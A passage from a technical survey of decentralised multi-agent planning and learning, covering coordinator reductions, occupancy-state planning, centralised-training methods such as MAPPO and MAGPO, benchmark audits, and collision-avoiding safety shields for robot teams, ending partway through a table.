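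Lu and Li also prove that below the threshold no optimal rule for controller 1 is "tame". Tame functions include all those made of finitely many pieces built from polynomials, roots, exponentials and logarithms. Under an optimal rule, the ratio x₁/x₀ keeps fluctuating as x₀ grows, which no tame function allows. No rule with finitely many sloped steps can therefore be exactly optimal, though such rules may still come arbitrarily close to the optimal cost. The theorem does not rule out a formula for the optimal cost itself.

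The general two-stage problem had no closed-form solution as of November 2026, according to Zhu and Başar (2026) in *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling*. They study longer chains, where each middle controller must read the previous controller's signal and send a new one with the same action. Even with the signalling controllers restricted to linear rules, a three-stage example had three local minima, and which one was best changed abruptly with the variance of the starting number.

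### A coordinator that hands out prescriptions

Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2013) showed how to convert a decentralised problem exactly into a problem for one decision-maker. They separate the information that all agents share, c_t, from the information that only agent i has, p_t^i, and imagine a coordinator that sees only c_t. Because good actions depend on private information, the coordinator gives each agent a prescription rather than an action. The prescription is a function γ_i from private information to an action, which the agent applies to p_t^i.

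In the rescue problem, the rescuers share no observations, and each has one private signal. The coordinator can give each rescuer one of four prescriptions: always go left, always go right, follow the signal, or go against it. It compares the 16 pairs and picks "follow, follow" when the penalty for splitting up is −2 and "always left, always left" when the penalty is −20.

Over several steps, the coordinator faces a POMDP whose hidden state consists of the real state and everybody's private information. It keeps the belief

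Π_t(s, p) = Pr(s_t = s, p_t = p | c_t),

which it updates with Bayes' rule whenever new common information arrives. Any set of local policies corresponds to a way of handing out prescriptions, and the reverse is also true, so the two problems have the same best reward.

The resulting policy can run on separate robots, unlike one that needs the global state. The coordinator uses only common information, so every robot can run a copy of it and compute the same prescriptions. Each robot then applies its own prescription to its private observations.

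The difficulty now lies in the number of prescriptions. An agent with |A_i| actions and |P_i| possible pieces of private information has |A_i|^|P_i| prescriptions. In Garrido-Merchán's example, two agents with three actions and four private observations each have 3⁴ = 81 prescriptions apiece, which makes 6,561 pairs. Three agents with four actions and eight private observations each have 4⁸ = 65,536 apiece, so the coordinator must choose among about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ combinations at a single step.

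The method therefore works best when agents soon share most of what they see. If the two agents in Dec-Tiger shared everything with a one-step delay, each agent's only private information would be its latest sound. Each would then have 3² = 9 prescriptions, and the coordinator would compare 81 pairs at each step. Without sharing, each agent has eight possible histories by the fourth step, which gives 3⁸ = 6,561 prescriptions per agent and about 43 million pairs for that step alone.

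### Planning over occupancy states

If the agents share nothing during a run, the coordinator learns nothing new. It can still calculate the probability ξ_t(s, h) that, under the rules it has chosen, the state at time t is s and the agents' joint history is h. This distribution is called the occupancy state, and Dibangoye, Amato, Buffet and Charpillet (2016) used it to plan for Dec-POMDPs.

In the rescue problem, the occupancy state after the signals arrive has eight entries. The four entries with the victim on the left are 0.32 for two "left" signals, 0.08 for each of the two mixed pairs and 0.02 for two "right" signals. The four entries for the right door mirror these.

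At each step, the planner chooses a decision rule δ_t^i for every agent, which maps each of that agent's possible histories to an action. If the joint history h leads to the joint action a, and the agents then observe o, the next occupancy state is

ξ_{t+1}(s′, hao) = Σ_s ξ_t(s, h) P(s′ | s, a) O(o | a, s′).

The formula covers all possible observations at once, so its result doesn't depend on which ones occur. The Dec-POMDP therefore becomes a deterministic planning problem, in which a given choice of decision rules always leads from one occupancy state to the same next one. The planning happens before the robots start, and each robot then follows rules that depend only on its local history. The optimal value is also convex and piecewise linear in the occupancy state, as it is in an ordinary belief, so techniques from single-agent solvers carry over.

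For Dec-Tiger, with two states and two sounds per agent, the numbers grow as follows.

| Sounds each agent has heard | Histories per agent | Decision rules per agent at this step | Entries in the occupancy state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 81 | 32 |
| 3 | 8 | 6,561 | 128 |
| 10 | 1,024 | More than 10⁴⁸⁸ | 2,097,152 |

Multiplying the first three numbers of decision rules gives the 2,187 policies from before. The reduction replaces one choice among complete policies with a sequence of choices among fewer options, but the number of options soon becomes enormous as well. Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye (2026), in *Conservative Policy Iteration for Zero-Sum POSGs*, encounter the same problem in games between two opponents, where the size of the occupancy state also grows exponentially with the number of steps.

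A cleverer exact reduction can't avoid this growth in general. If a polynomial-time method could turn every Dec-POMDP into a POMDP of polynomial size, NEXP-complete problems would be solvable with polynomial memory. As Garrido-Merchán points out, PSPACE would then equal NEXP, which researchers consider very unlikely.

### What current planners can solve

Practical planners give up some of the history, the guarantee of an optimal policy, or both. Sinha and colleagues limit each agent to a few memory states. Each agent's policy takes the current observation and memory state and returns an action and the next memory state. The algorithm improves one agent's rule at one time step while holding everything else fixed, and repeats this until no such change helps. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the model and the memory.

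This kind of search can get stuck. In one of their examples, two agents earn 2 if both choose A, 6 if both choose B and −10 if their choices differ. If each starts by choosing A 90% of the time, A gives the first agent an average of 0.8, while B gives −8.4. The first agent therefore settles on A, the other does the same, and neither can then gain by switching alone.

To avoid such traps, the algorithm begins with an objective that gives extra weight to high rewards, (1/λ) log E[exp(λX)], where X is the reward. In the example, at λ = 1, A is worth about 1.9 and B about 3.7, so the first agent moves to B. The algorithm gradually lowers λ to zero, which restores the ordinary expected reward. It also mixes each new rule with the old one so that the agents don't stop exploring too early.

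Sinha and colleagues compared the method, RS-CPI, with two planners that use histories. FB-HSVI searches over occupancy states and groups similar histories, and PF-MAA* is a heuristic search. RS-CPI had two memory states per agent, and its scores are the best from five starting points.

| Problem and number of steps | FB-HSVI | PF-MAA* | RS-CPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec-Tiger, 10 | 15.18 | 15.18 | 13.76 |
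| Dec-Tiger, 100 | 170.90 | 170.91 | 120.30 |
| Recycling robots, 1,000 | Not reported | 3,078.02 | 3,077.63 |
| Box pushing, 50 | 1,134.70 | 1,209.80 | 1,192.46 |
| Mars rovers, 100 | 249.92 | 234.06 | 252.63 |

Two memory states are enough for most of these problems, but not for Dec-Tiger, where an agent must count how often it has heard the tiger on each side. Over 100 steps of Dec-Tiger, agents with no memory scored −123 and agents with four memory states scored 152. Without the gradual mixing of old and new rules, agents with two memory states scored −200, the same score they get by listening at every step. Mars rovers is a much larger problem, yet agents with no memory also scored 252.63. The size of a benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how much memory its agents need.

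*Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (You, Schutz and colleagues, 2026) handles much larger models by limiting randomness to the starting state. Every action has a fixed result, and every observation is a fixed function of the state and the last joint action. If all agents but one have fixed policies, the remaining agent faces a deterministic POMDP, for which fast solvers exist. The paper's planner, IDPP, solves this problem for each agent in turn until the policies stop improving.

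The experiments compare IDPP with MCJESP, an earlier planner that also improves one agent at a time, on two problems. In the first, two travellers must reach their goals on a road network where some roads may be blocked. Each sees nearby roads and the other's position, so a traveller can learn that a road is open by watching the other use it. In the second, two robots collect boxes, and each sees only the nine cells around it. The table gives each planner's average reward and computing time.

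| Problem | States | IDPP's starting policies | IDPP | MCJESP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travellers, 3 × 3 grid, 5 uncertain roads | About 2,600 | 682 | 913 in 2 s | 874 in 159 s |
| Travellers, 5 × 5 grid, 14 uncertain roads | Over 10 million | 517 | 873 in 28 min | 531 in 69 min |
| Collecting, 5 × 5 grid, 4 boxes | About 2.8 million | 186 | 316 in 78 min | 237 in 142 min |

IDPP starts from a policy in which each agent plans as if its teammate could see the whole state. The policy improves greatly after that, which shows how much this assumption hurts performance. MAA*, a planner that guarantees an optimal policy, ran out of memory on the smallest traveller problem with only ten steps, so it is unknown how far IDPP's results are from optimal. IDPP also does not apply to robots whose wheels slip or whose sensors are noisy.

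Both new planners stop at an equilibrium, where no agent can improve the team's reward by changing its own policy alone. A team may have many equilibria, some much worse than others. Even equally good ones may be incompatible, as Garrido-Merchán shows with two agents that score 1 if they send the same symbol. One planning run may settle on "always 0" and another on "always 1". Each pair scores 1, but an agent from the first run scores nothing with a partner from the second. Similarly, if one run has two robots keep left when they meet in a narrow aisle and another has them keep right, an operator who replaces one robot's controller with a version from the other run could cause a collision.

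## Training with global information, acting on local information

Exact planners handle only small teams, so most researchers train local policies by trial and error in a simulator. Centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE) uses the simulator's global state to guide learning, but each robot's policy takes as input only what that robot will observe once deployed.

### What each part reads

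MAPPO is a standard CTDE algorithm and the usual baseline for newer ones. *TANDEM* (Saleh Abadi, Eck and Soh, 2026) describes MAPPO's two learned parts, a policy that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how well the agents are doing.

| Part | What it reads | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Local policy π(a_i \| h_i) | One agent's local history | Runs on the robot |
| Critic V(s) | The global state | Discarded |
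| Learning algorithm | All agents' experience and the team reward | Discarded |

In each round of training, the robots act in the simulator for a while, choosing every action from their local histories. The critic learns to predict the team's future reward from the global state. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each step, which measures how much better things went than the critic had predicted. In its simplest form, the advantage is

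r + γV(s′) − V(s).

Training then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely under each policy and the others less likely. MAPPO limits the benefit of changing an action's probability in one round, so that one batch of experience doesn't change the policy too much. With a limit of 20%, raising the probability of an action with a positive advantage from 0.5 to 0.7 improves the training objective no more than raising it to 0.6.

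MAPPO's critic makes learning more stable, but it doesn't take the agents' actions as input, so it doesn't estimate how much each agent contributed to the result, which COMA's critic is designed to do.

When training ends, the engineers discard the critic and load the policies onto the robots, which then operate without the global state or the team reward. CTDE still needs a simulator that supplies both during training, and it assumes that the robots will work with the teammates they trained with.

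### Why this avoids copying an unexecutable policy

At the blind corner, a robot that copied a central expert drove into an occupied crossing on 21% of visits. Suppose that going east earns 1 if the crossing is clear and −10 if another robot is coming, while waiting earns 0. A second robot is coming on 30% of visits, so going east earns on average

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−10) = −2.3.

The critic's input includes the second robot, so its evaluations favour going east on some visits and discourage it on others. The CTDE policy receives the same observation on all of these visits, and the combined effect of its updates is that it learns to wait. The copy still goes east 70% of the time and averages a reward of about −1.6 per visit.

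Waiting is the better choice only because the collision penalty is so large. If the penalty were 2 instead of 10, going east would earn an average reward of 0.1, and CTDE would train a policy that drives through every time and collides on 30% of visits.

CTDE can also miss a good policy that the agents could execute. In the two-door example, suppose agent 2 may leave both doors shut for a reward of 0, and the team starts by never signalling and never opening a door. If agent 1 alone starts to signal, the team loses 1. If agent 2 alone changes how it would respond to a signal, the reward stays at 0, because agent 1 never signals. The team can therefore stay at 0 although the best decentralised policy earns 9. A perfect critic doesn't help, because neither change alone increases the reward.

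Even a single agent can get stuck like this. DeWeese and Qu (2026), in *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes*, use an example with two positions, left and right, in which the agent must follow the same rule in both. Changing position costs 2, staying on the left costs 1 per step, and staying on the right is free. With γ = 0.8 and a 60% chance of starting on the left, always choosing "left" costs 5.4 and always choosing "right" costs 1.2. But an agent that always chooses "left" has no reason to change, because ordinary training evaluates one move to the right followed by the old policy, which costs 2 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.8 from the left position, compared with 5 for staying there.

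If the agent kept choosing "right" for four steps before going back to its old policy, the cost would fall to about 4.5 and the change would look worthwhile. DeWeese and Qu build this into training by sampling a deterministic policy and keeping it for k steps. They prove that the result approaches the best deterministic policy exponentially fast as k grows. However, their method optimises a probability distribution over all the deterministic policies the team could use, of which there are an enormous number.

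### When a better-informed critic misleads

A critic that takes only the state as input can give biased advantage estimates when the policy depends on history, because the state doesn't record what an agent has observed.

For example, suppose a single agent faces the two doors and can walk away for a reward of 0. Listening gives a reward of −1 and reveals the safe door, and opening that door gives 10. The agent always opens the safe door after listening, but it listens in only 5% of runs and otherwise walks away. The state is which door is safe, and listening doesn't change that, so the critic must give the same value before and after listening. In 100 runs, there are 100 situations before the choice, with total returns of 5 × 9 = 45, and five after listening, with total returns of 50. The critic's value is the average, 95/105, or about 0.9.

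The one-step advantage of listening is then −1 + 0.9 − 0.9 = −1, and the advantage of walking away is 0 − 0.9 = −0.9. Training therefore makes listening rarer, even though it is worth 9 more than walking away. If the critic also received the agent's history as input, it would give a value of 10 after listening, and the advantage of listening would correctly be 9 higher than that of walking away.

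MAPPO reduces this bias by adding later prediction errors to the advantage, each multiplied by a further factor λ. With λ = 0.95, the advantage of listening becomes −1 + 0.95 × 9.1 = 7.6, so the agent learns to listen. But if the agent doesn't use the information until 50 steps later, the factor is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.08, and listening loses most of its credit. The bias disappears if the algorithm uses the full return to the end of the run and subtracts V(s) only as a baseline, though full returns are noisier.

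Extra information can also make the policy updates noisier. At the blind corner, a central critic, which uses the global state, scores going east as either +1 or −10, with a standard deviation of about 5. A fully trained critic that uses only the robot's history scores it as −2.3 every time. Both critics push the policy in the same direction on average, but training with the central critic takes more data.

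In other cases a central critic reduces noise. Suppose some shifts are so busy that the team's return is 20 lower whatever the robots do. A critic that takes the workload as input can subtract this difference, but one without it leaves 20-point swings in every update. Local critics are also harder to train because unobserved teammates keep changing their behaviour.

Saleh Abadi and colleagues cite Lyu and colleagues (2021, 2023), who found that even a fully trained central critic is not strictly better than one that uses local histories. Saleh Abadi and colleagues also argue that advantages estimated with a central critic have high variance when the state is hidden, but they only sketch the proof and don't compare this variance with a local critic's. Which critic works better probably depends on the task, and on whether the hidden information affects all actions alike or changes which action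 is best.

### MAGPO: a guide that stays close to the robots

In MAPPO, global information reaches the robots only through the critic's scores. MAGPO, the algorithm that Li and colleagues propose, also uses a central policy to choose actions during training, which lets a team try coordinated changes. It keeps this policy, the guide, close to what separate robots can do. Each round has four steps:

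1. The guide controls the team and collects experience. It chooses the agents' actions one after another, so each choice can depend on the earlier ones.
2. Reinforcement learning improves the guide.
3. The local policies move as close as they can to the improved guide.
4. The guide is set equal to the local policies, and the next round starts.

If π_k is the current set of local policies, the improved guide is

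μ(a | s) ∝ π_k(a | s) exp(ηQ(s, a)),

where Q is the expected future reward of a joint action and η is the step size. The new local policies are those that minimise KL(π ‖ μ), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

Suppose two robots earn 1 if they enter different aisles and 0 otherwise, and each starts by choosing left or right with equal probability. With η = 3, the improved guide sends them into different aisles 95% of the time, split evenly between the two possible arrangements. Local policies that matched each robot's average behaviour would still choose at random and succeed half the time. MAGPO's divergence heavily penalises joint actions that the guide rarely takes, so the local policies settle on one arrangement. After a single round, one robot goes left with probability 0.93, the other goes right with probability 0.93,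 and they succeed 87% of the time.

Li and colleagues prove that no round makes the local policies worse. The divergence can be written as

KL(π ‖ μ) = KL(π ‖ π_k) − η E_π[Q] + a constant.

For the old policies, the first term on the right is zero. The new policies' total is no higher, so any distance from the old ones must be matched by a gain in expected Q. According to the main text, every round strictly improves the team, but the proof in the appendix shows only that the team gets no worse. In the aisle example with η = 1, the exact update leaves both robots choosing at random indefinitely.

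The theorem also assumes that every agent observes the global state. The proof adjusts the local policies separately in each state. A robot at a blind corner can't do this, because it must act the same way in two states that look identical to it. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the partially observable problems that MAGPO is meant for.

The practical algorithm keeps the ratio between the guide's and the local policy's probability for an action roughly between 1/δ and δ, rather than fully resetting the guide. It also trains the local policies partly on reward. The best δ depends on the task. A tight limit helped when the guide tended to find plans that separate agents couldn't carry out, but slowed learning when its plans were easy to follow.

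Li and colleagues tested MAGPO on 43 tasks in six environments, with ten training runs per task. The guide's input was the agents' pooled observations, not the true state. They compared MAGPO with MAPPO and a similar method, HAPPO, with students that copied a central teacher during training, and with Sable and MAT, which keep central control when acting. The table shows five of the tasks. Scores are rewards for the first four tasks and the share of battles won for the last, and higher is better.

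| Task | MAGPO | Copying a teacher | MAPPO | Sable (central control) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing numbers with a given sum, 5 agents | 157.6 | 19.6 | 142.5 | 48.4 |
| Tiny warehouse, 4 robots | 31.0 | 14.4 | 26.3 | 43.6 |
| Medium warehouse, 4 robots, hard version | 8.5 | 4.8 | 2.8 | 6.8 |
| Covering landmarks, 5 agents | −18.7 | −20.4 | −22.8 | −12.8 |
| StarCraft-style battle, 10 random units | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

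They report that MAGPO beat every other decentralised method on 32 tasks and every other method of any kind on 20, though some of these wins are tiny. In the published scores, which are given to two decimal places, MAGPO is ahead of the other decentralised methods on 27 tasks, level with the best of them on 11 and behind on five. The 27 include all 15 warehouse tasks.

The warehouse results are the most convincing, because plain copying did badly there even when the teacher was good. In the tiny warehouse with four robots, MAGPO made up a little over half of the difference between the copied policy and central control. The number-choosing task is weaker evidence against copying. Li and colleagues suggest that its teacher learned a policy that separate agents can't reproduce, but the teacher was also poor, since Sable scored only 48.4 there with central control.

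MAGPO doesn't solve the signalling problem either. Its guide has pooled observations, so it can open the safe door without any signal. Keeping the guide close to the local policies stops it from relying too heavily on those observations, but gives it no incentive to signal.

### Three other ways to use central information

Other researchers have tried handing control over gradually, cleaning up the teacher's policy before copying it, and using the central critic only where the local view is misleading. The table compares each method with the strongest other method that acts on local information, giving its clearest win and its weakest result.

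| Method | Central information in training | Training runs | Clearest win | Weakest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDCA | All agents' histories | 5 | Hallway: 80.4% against 12.4% | StarCraft map 6h_vs_8z: 63.2% against 57.6% |
| MoSDOT | Recorded joint observations and actions | 6 | Covering landmarks: 82.6 against 65.8 | Randomised StarCraft battles: 11.9 against 14.0 |
| TANDEM | Global state | 1 | Larger discovery map: 6.91 against 5.48 | Fast-changing wildfire: 306.6 against 315.3 |

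*Communication-Enhanced Tutoring for Efficient Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wojtala, Stefańczyk and colleagues, 2025) presents DDCA, a method that trains a central tutor and local students together. The tutor combines what all the agents have seen so far, and each student learns to predict the tutor's preferred action from its own history. The tutor controls the team at first. The probability that it does so falls exponentially, reaching 1% about three quarters of the way through training on StarCraft, so the data increasingly comes from situations the students create.

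DDCA also changes the tutor's goal. When the tutor estimates the value of the next step, half the time it assumes that an agent will take the student's action instead of the tutor's. In the two-door example, this would make signalling worthwhile. The value would be ½ × 10 + ½ × (−45) = −17.5 without a signal, and 10 − 1 = 9 with a signal that the students have learned to follow.

In Hallway, three agents start in corridors of different lengths and must all step into a shared goal at the same time, without seeing one another. None of 13 other CTDE algorithms, including MAPPO, COMA and QMIX, solved it. DDCA averaged 80.4%, against 96.1% for a tutor whose agents kept communicating. The standard deviation over DDCA's five runs was 22.5 points, so some runs were well below the average, although Wojtala and colleagues describe the task as solved. On the StarCraft map 6h_vs_8z, the spread was 32.4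 points, and DDCA did better without its changes to the tutor and the data.

Lee and colleagues' method, MoSDOT, ties each region of the teacher's random input to one valid joint action. Each joint action gets a share of the random inputs that matches how often it occurs. MoSDOT learns from a fixed set of recordings, so the agents never experiment. It helped most when the recordings contained varied behaviour. On the landmark task with data from random behaviour, MoSDOT scored 75.9 and the best rival scored 34.4. With expert data, it scored 104.4, below the best rival's 114.9.

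The method did poorly in ten-against-ten battles, with 9.4 compared with 14.6. Lee and colleagues suggest that so many agents rarely repeat a joint action, which leaves few patterns to find. The students in these tests also had no shared random signal to help them coordinate.

TANDEM computes two advantages for each action from one critic, A_G with the global state and A_L with everything the agent can't observe masked out. If both have the same sign, the policy trains on A_L alone. If the signs differ, it trains on a mixture,

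χA_G + (1 − χ)A_L,

where χ rises from 0 towards 1 as the disagreement grows. Suppose the local view rates an action at +1 and the global view at −4, and the product of the two, 4 in size, is typical of the spread in that batch. Then χ is tanh(1) = 0.76 and the policy trains on about −2.8, so the global view prevails.

TANDEM had the best average on eight of nine set-ups, and its lead over all six other methods was statistically significant on five. But Saleh Abadi and colleagues trained each method only once per set-up. Their significance tests cover 100 test episodes of each trained policy, so they don't show how much the results would change with another training run.

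Their experiments also give little support for withdrawing the critic. On the larger discovery map, always using the global advantage scored 9.10, well above the full method's 6.91. Never using it made a significant difference on only one set-up, a wildfire task in which agents and fires appear and disappear, where the score fell from 290.1 to 272.6. TANDEM also beat MAPPO on two control tasks where both views contained the same information and mixing them had no effect. Most of its lead may therefore come from a better critic network, and Saleh Abadi and colleagues list a comparison with matched networks as future work.

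### Whether the benchmarks test the problem

A high score on a partially observable task is evidence that agents can cope with hidden information only if they need that information to do well. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) checked whether agents need it in 37 scenarios from seven benchmark suites. They trained agents with MAPPO and with IPPO, a version in which each agent has its own critic, and ran every configuration with ten random seeds.

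Each kind of agent was trained with and without memory. A reactive policy saw only the current observation, while a recurrent policy also carried a summary of the past. Runs were paired by seed and algorithm. A recurrent policy counted as benefiting from memory only if it scored reliably higher than its reactive counterpart and its actions depended on the past in ways that the current observation didn't explain.

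Three further criteria concerned teammates: whether an agent's private information helped to predict a teammate's action, whether agents' simultaneous actions were linked beyond what their observations explained, and whether an agent's past behaviour helped to predict what a teammate did later.

| Suite | Memory helps | Private information predicts teammates | Simultaneous coordination | Coordination over time |
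|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE (moving particles) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| SMAX V1 (StarCraft-style battles) | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| SMAX V2 (randomised battles) | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| MaBrax (robot bodies with shared control) | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Hanabi (card game) | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Overcooked V1 (shared kitchen) | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
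| Overcooked V2 (kitchen with hidden information) | 0 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 11 of 11 |

Memory helped in 16 of the 37 scenarios, or 43%. MPE was the only suite in which every scenario met all four criteria. In one of its tasks, a speaker that can't move sees the goal and must use a narrow message channel to guide a listener that can't see it. Agents with memory scored 14.8 points higher there than reactive ones.

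The 43% figure depends on the algorithms as well as the tasks. Hanabi players can see everyone's cards but their own and have to interpret hints, yet recurrent agents did no better than reactive ones. Tessera and colleagues attribute this to MAPPO and IPPO using memory poorly, so a better algorithm might still benefit from it. Overcooked V1 is fully observable, so memory shouldn't matter there, and excluding its five scenarios raises the share to half.

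The criteria about teammates are easier to meet, because a scenario passes if any agent under any training method scores above the average for shuffled data. This can happen by chance, so the counts in the last three columns are probably too high.

MAGPO's evaluation overlaps with only two of these suites, MPE and SMAX, which supply 13 of its 43 tasks. On MPE's landmark task, MAGPO beat the other decentralised methods with three and five agents but fell slightly behind plain copying with ten. Central control was clearly better at all three sizes. Much of the loss from decentralisation therefore remains on MPE, the one suite that passed the whole audit.

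### Coordination by habit

Agents can also score well by settling on fixed habits. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey et al., 2025) describes a game in which four agents each choose an action and predict the others' actions. The agents share a reward for correct predictions, and each sees only its two neighbours' actions from the previous step.

| Agents | Score with the original team | Score after replacing two teammates |
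|---|---|---|
| With memory | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| Reactive | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| With memory, no observations | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| Reactive, no observations | 9.23 | 4.62 |

Agents that observed nothing did almost as well as the others, because the team learned to repeat predictable actions. When the researchers replaced two of the four agents with ones that followed fixed cycles, every kind of team lost about half its score or more. The original game hadn't required agents to follow such cycles, but agents with memory could learn to do so if they trained with these partners from the start. Agents without observations could not. The study used only IPPO, so it doesn't show whether a central critic would change the outcome.

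The best decentralised policy may depend on the team's habits, so relying on them isn't a mistake in itself. But testing with the original team can't show what happens when a newcomer, such as a person in the aisle, doesn't share those habits, so testers also need to try the policy with different teammates.

The number of test episodes also matters for safety. The experiments with MAGPO, DDCA, MoSDOT and TANDEM measure average rewards or win rates, but not violations of a safety rule. Li and colleagues evaluated each policy on 32 episodes at a time. Even if a policy had no collisions in 32 independent episodes, its true collision rate could be as high as 9% at the usual 95% confidence level. With the 100 episodes used for TANDEM, the limit would be 3%. Showing that a policy collides in fewer than one in 1,000 episodes would take about 3,000 episodes without a collision.

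## Turning a central safety filter into local ones

If its model is correct, a shield can guarantee that robots never collide, which test runs can't prove. Engineers can add a shield to almost any learning algorithm. But the standard construction for a team produces a central shield, and robots that see only part of the warehouse can't run it.

### Computing a central shield

The engineer supplies a finite model that lists, for every state and joint action, all the states that may follow. The engineer also marks the bad states, such as any state in which two robots share a cell. The algorithm then works backwards from them:

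1. Label every bad state as unsafe.
2. In each state, permit only the joint actions that cannot lead to an unsafe state.
3. Label as unsafe every state that has no permitted joint action left.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no labels change.

The algorithm must stop because it has only finitely many states to label. If it labels a starting state as unsafe, no shield exists. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the search takes time linear in the size of the model.

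The repetition matters when a crash becomes unavoidable before it happens. Suppose a heavy robot approaches a parked one. At each step it can change its speed by at most one cell per step, and then it moves at the new speed. If its speed is 2 and there are no free cells ahead, it can only slow to 1, so it crashes. The first round labels this state unsafe. If its speed is 3 and there are two free cells ahead, it can brake to 2, but it then uses up both cells and ends in the state just labelled. The second round therefore labels this state unsafe as well. With three free cells the robot can still stop in time, so the shield lets it continue as long as it brakes.

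The finished shield blocks a joint action only if the action could make a violation unavoidable. Where that standard is too strict, engineers can set a risk limit instead. The usual rule permits an action whenever the lowest achievable risk from then on is below the limit, but *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that risk can build up past the limit under this rule. Suppose the limit is 10% and each shortcut a robot takes carries a risk of 8%. The shield permits the first shortcut because the robot could avoid all risk afterwards, and it permits each later shortcut for the same reason. After four shortcuts, the total risk is 28%.

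### Factored shields with a shared monitor

In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021), ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues applied central shields to teams of learning agents. They first tried larger penalties for collisions, but agents that learned independently still collided, and on two of four maps they stopped pursuing their targets. A central shield prevented every collision on all four maps by replacing each unsafe joint action with a safe one that changed as few agents' actions as possible. However, the researchers could not compute a central shield for more than two agents on these maps.

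One solution is to divide the map among several smaller shields. Suppose a corridor has six cells, with one shield for cells 1 to 3 and another for cells 4 to 6. Each shield checks only the robots in its own part. A robot that wants to move from cell 4 to cell 3 needs permission to leave one part and to enter the other. If another robot is staying in cell 3, the request fails and the robot waits. The shield for cells 4 to 6 allows for this by keeping other robots out of cell 4 until the first one has left.

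In two navigation tasks with four agents, MADDPG without shields averaged 207 and 14,419 collisions over 20,000 training episodes, while MADDPG with factored shields had none. The shielded agents sometimes lost reward, partly because they had to wait when moving between shields. On one of the two-agent maps, agents with factored shields scored 38.0, compared with 73.9 for a central shield and 30.4 for no shield.

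Factored shields remove the need for one filter that covers the whole team, but they still assume that every agent observes the joint state. They also need a shared monitor that collects the chosen actions, reconciles the shields' decisions and sends back corrections before any robot moves.

### Local shields for agents that see the same safety facts

*Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) removes the monitor and gives each agent its own shield, which the agent consults without communicating with the others. All agents must be able to work out the same safety label at each step, such as the robots' relative positions, but their other observations may differ.

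A central shield can't always run as separate copies, even when all agents see the same label. For example, if a rule requires an even number of agents to choose a certain action, no agent can tell from its own choice whether the joint action is safe. For separate copies to work, the permitted joint actions must form a product set, meaning that every combination of individually permitted actions is safe.

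Shields with memory raise another difficulty, because each agent must update its copy without knowing what the others did. Melcer and colleagues describe agents that control water valves and can observe the flow through each valve but not the positions of the other agents' valves. If no water flows through another agent's valve, it may be closed, or it may be open with no flow by chance. Separate agents can't use a shield whose next state depends on which is true.

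To find a product set, the algorithm starts with one safe joint action and tries to add individual actions one at a time. Suppose two robots stand on either side of an empty cell, and each can enter it or wait. The algorithm might start with both robots waiting. Adding "enter" for robot 1 creates only the joint action (enter, wait), which is safe. Adding "enter" for robot 2 as well would also permit (enter, enter), so the algorithm rejects it. Robot 1 now has right of way, and the shields exclude (wait, enter) although it is safe. (*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses contracts to make more of this safe behaviour available.)

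In practice, local shields can exclude few of the joint actions that the central shield permits. Two robots with five actions each have 25 joint actions. In the paper's grid worlds, the central shield permitted an average of 23.30 of them and the local shields 22.07, since most pairs of positions are too far apart for a collision. The robots never broke the safety rule, and neither kind of shield consistently gave higher rewards.

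In another test, the robots had momentum but could observe only their relative positions. Without a shield, robots with random starting positions committed about 116 violations in 100 test episodes. The shielded robots committed none, because their shields could infer velocity from successive positions.

This method still doesn't work for robots with different views. If robot 1 can see robot 3 but robot 2 can't, robots 1 and 2 have no shared label that includes robot 3's position.

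### Local shields for agents that see different things

Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2024), in *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments*, remove the shared label. They start from a central shield, where CS(q) is the set of safe joint actions in state q. For each state, the method chooses a set of actions A_i^q for every agent i so that

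A_1^q × … × A_k^q ⊆ CS(q).

If the agents knew the state, they could use these sets directly. But agent i knows only its observation o_i. Let R_i(o_i) be all the states in which agent i might receive that observation. Its local shield permits only the actions that appear in its chosen set for every one of those states:

DS_i(o_i) = ⋂ A_i^q, over all q in R_i(o_i).

The true state is always one of the states in R_i(o_i), so each agent's permitted actions lie within its chosen set for the true state. Any combination of the agents' permitted actions is therefore safe. However, an agent's intersection may be empty, which would leave it with no permitted action.

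A state usually has several possible product sets. Melcer and colleagues consider only sets to which no action can be safely added. At the empty cell, there are two: robot 1 may enter or wait while robot 2 must wait, or the reverse. To find these sets, the algorithm starts by permitting every action. For each unsafe joint action that is still possible, it makes one alternative per agent by removing that agent's part of the action. Here, one alternative removes "enter" from robot 1, and the other removes it from robot 2.

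### An example in which the choice matters

Melcer and colleagues use a two-agent example to show why the choice of product sets matters. Each agent has actions a0 and a1. The agents must choose the same action in state s0 and opposite actions in state s1. Only agent 1 can tell the states apart.

In s0 the safe joint actions are (a0, a0) and (a1, a1). A product set containing both would also contain the unsafe pairs (a0, a1) and (a1, a0), so each safe product set contains just one pair. The same is true in s1, so there are four ways to choose one set for each state.

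| Set chosen for s0 | Set chosen for s1 | Agent 2's permitted actions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
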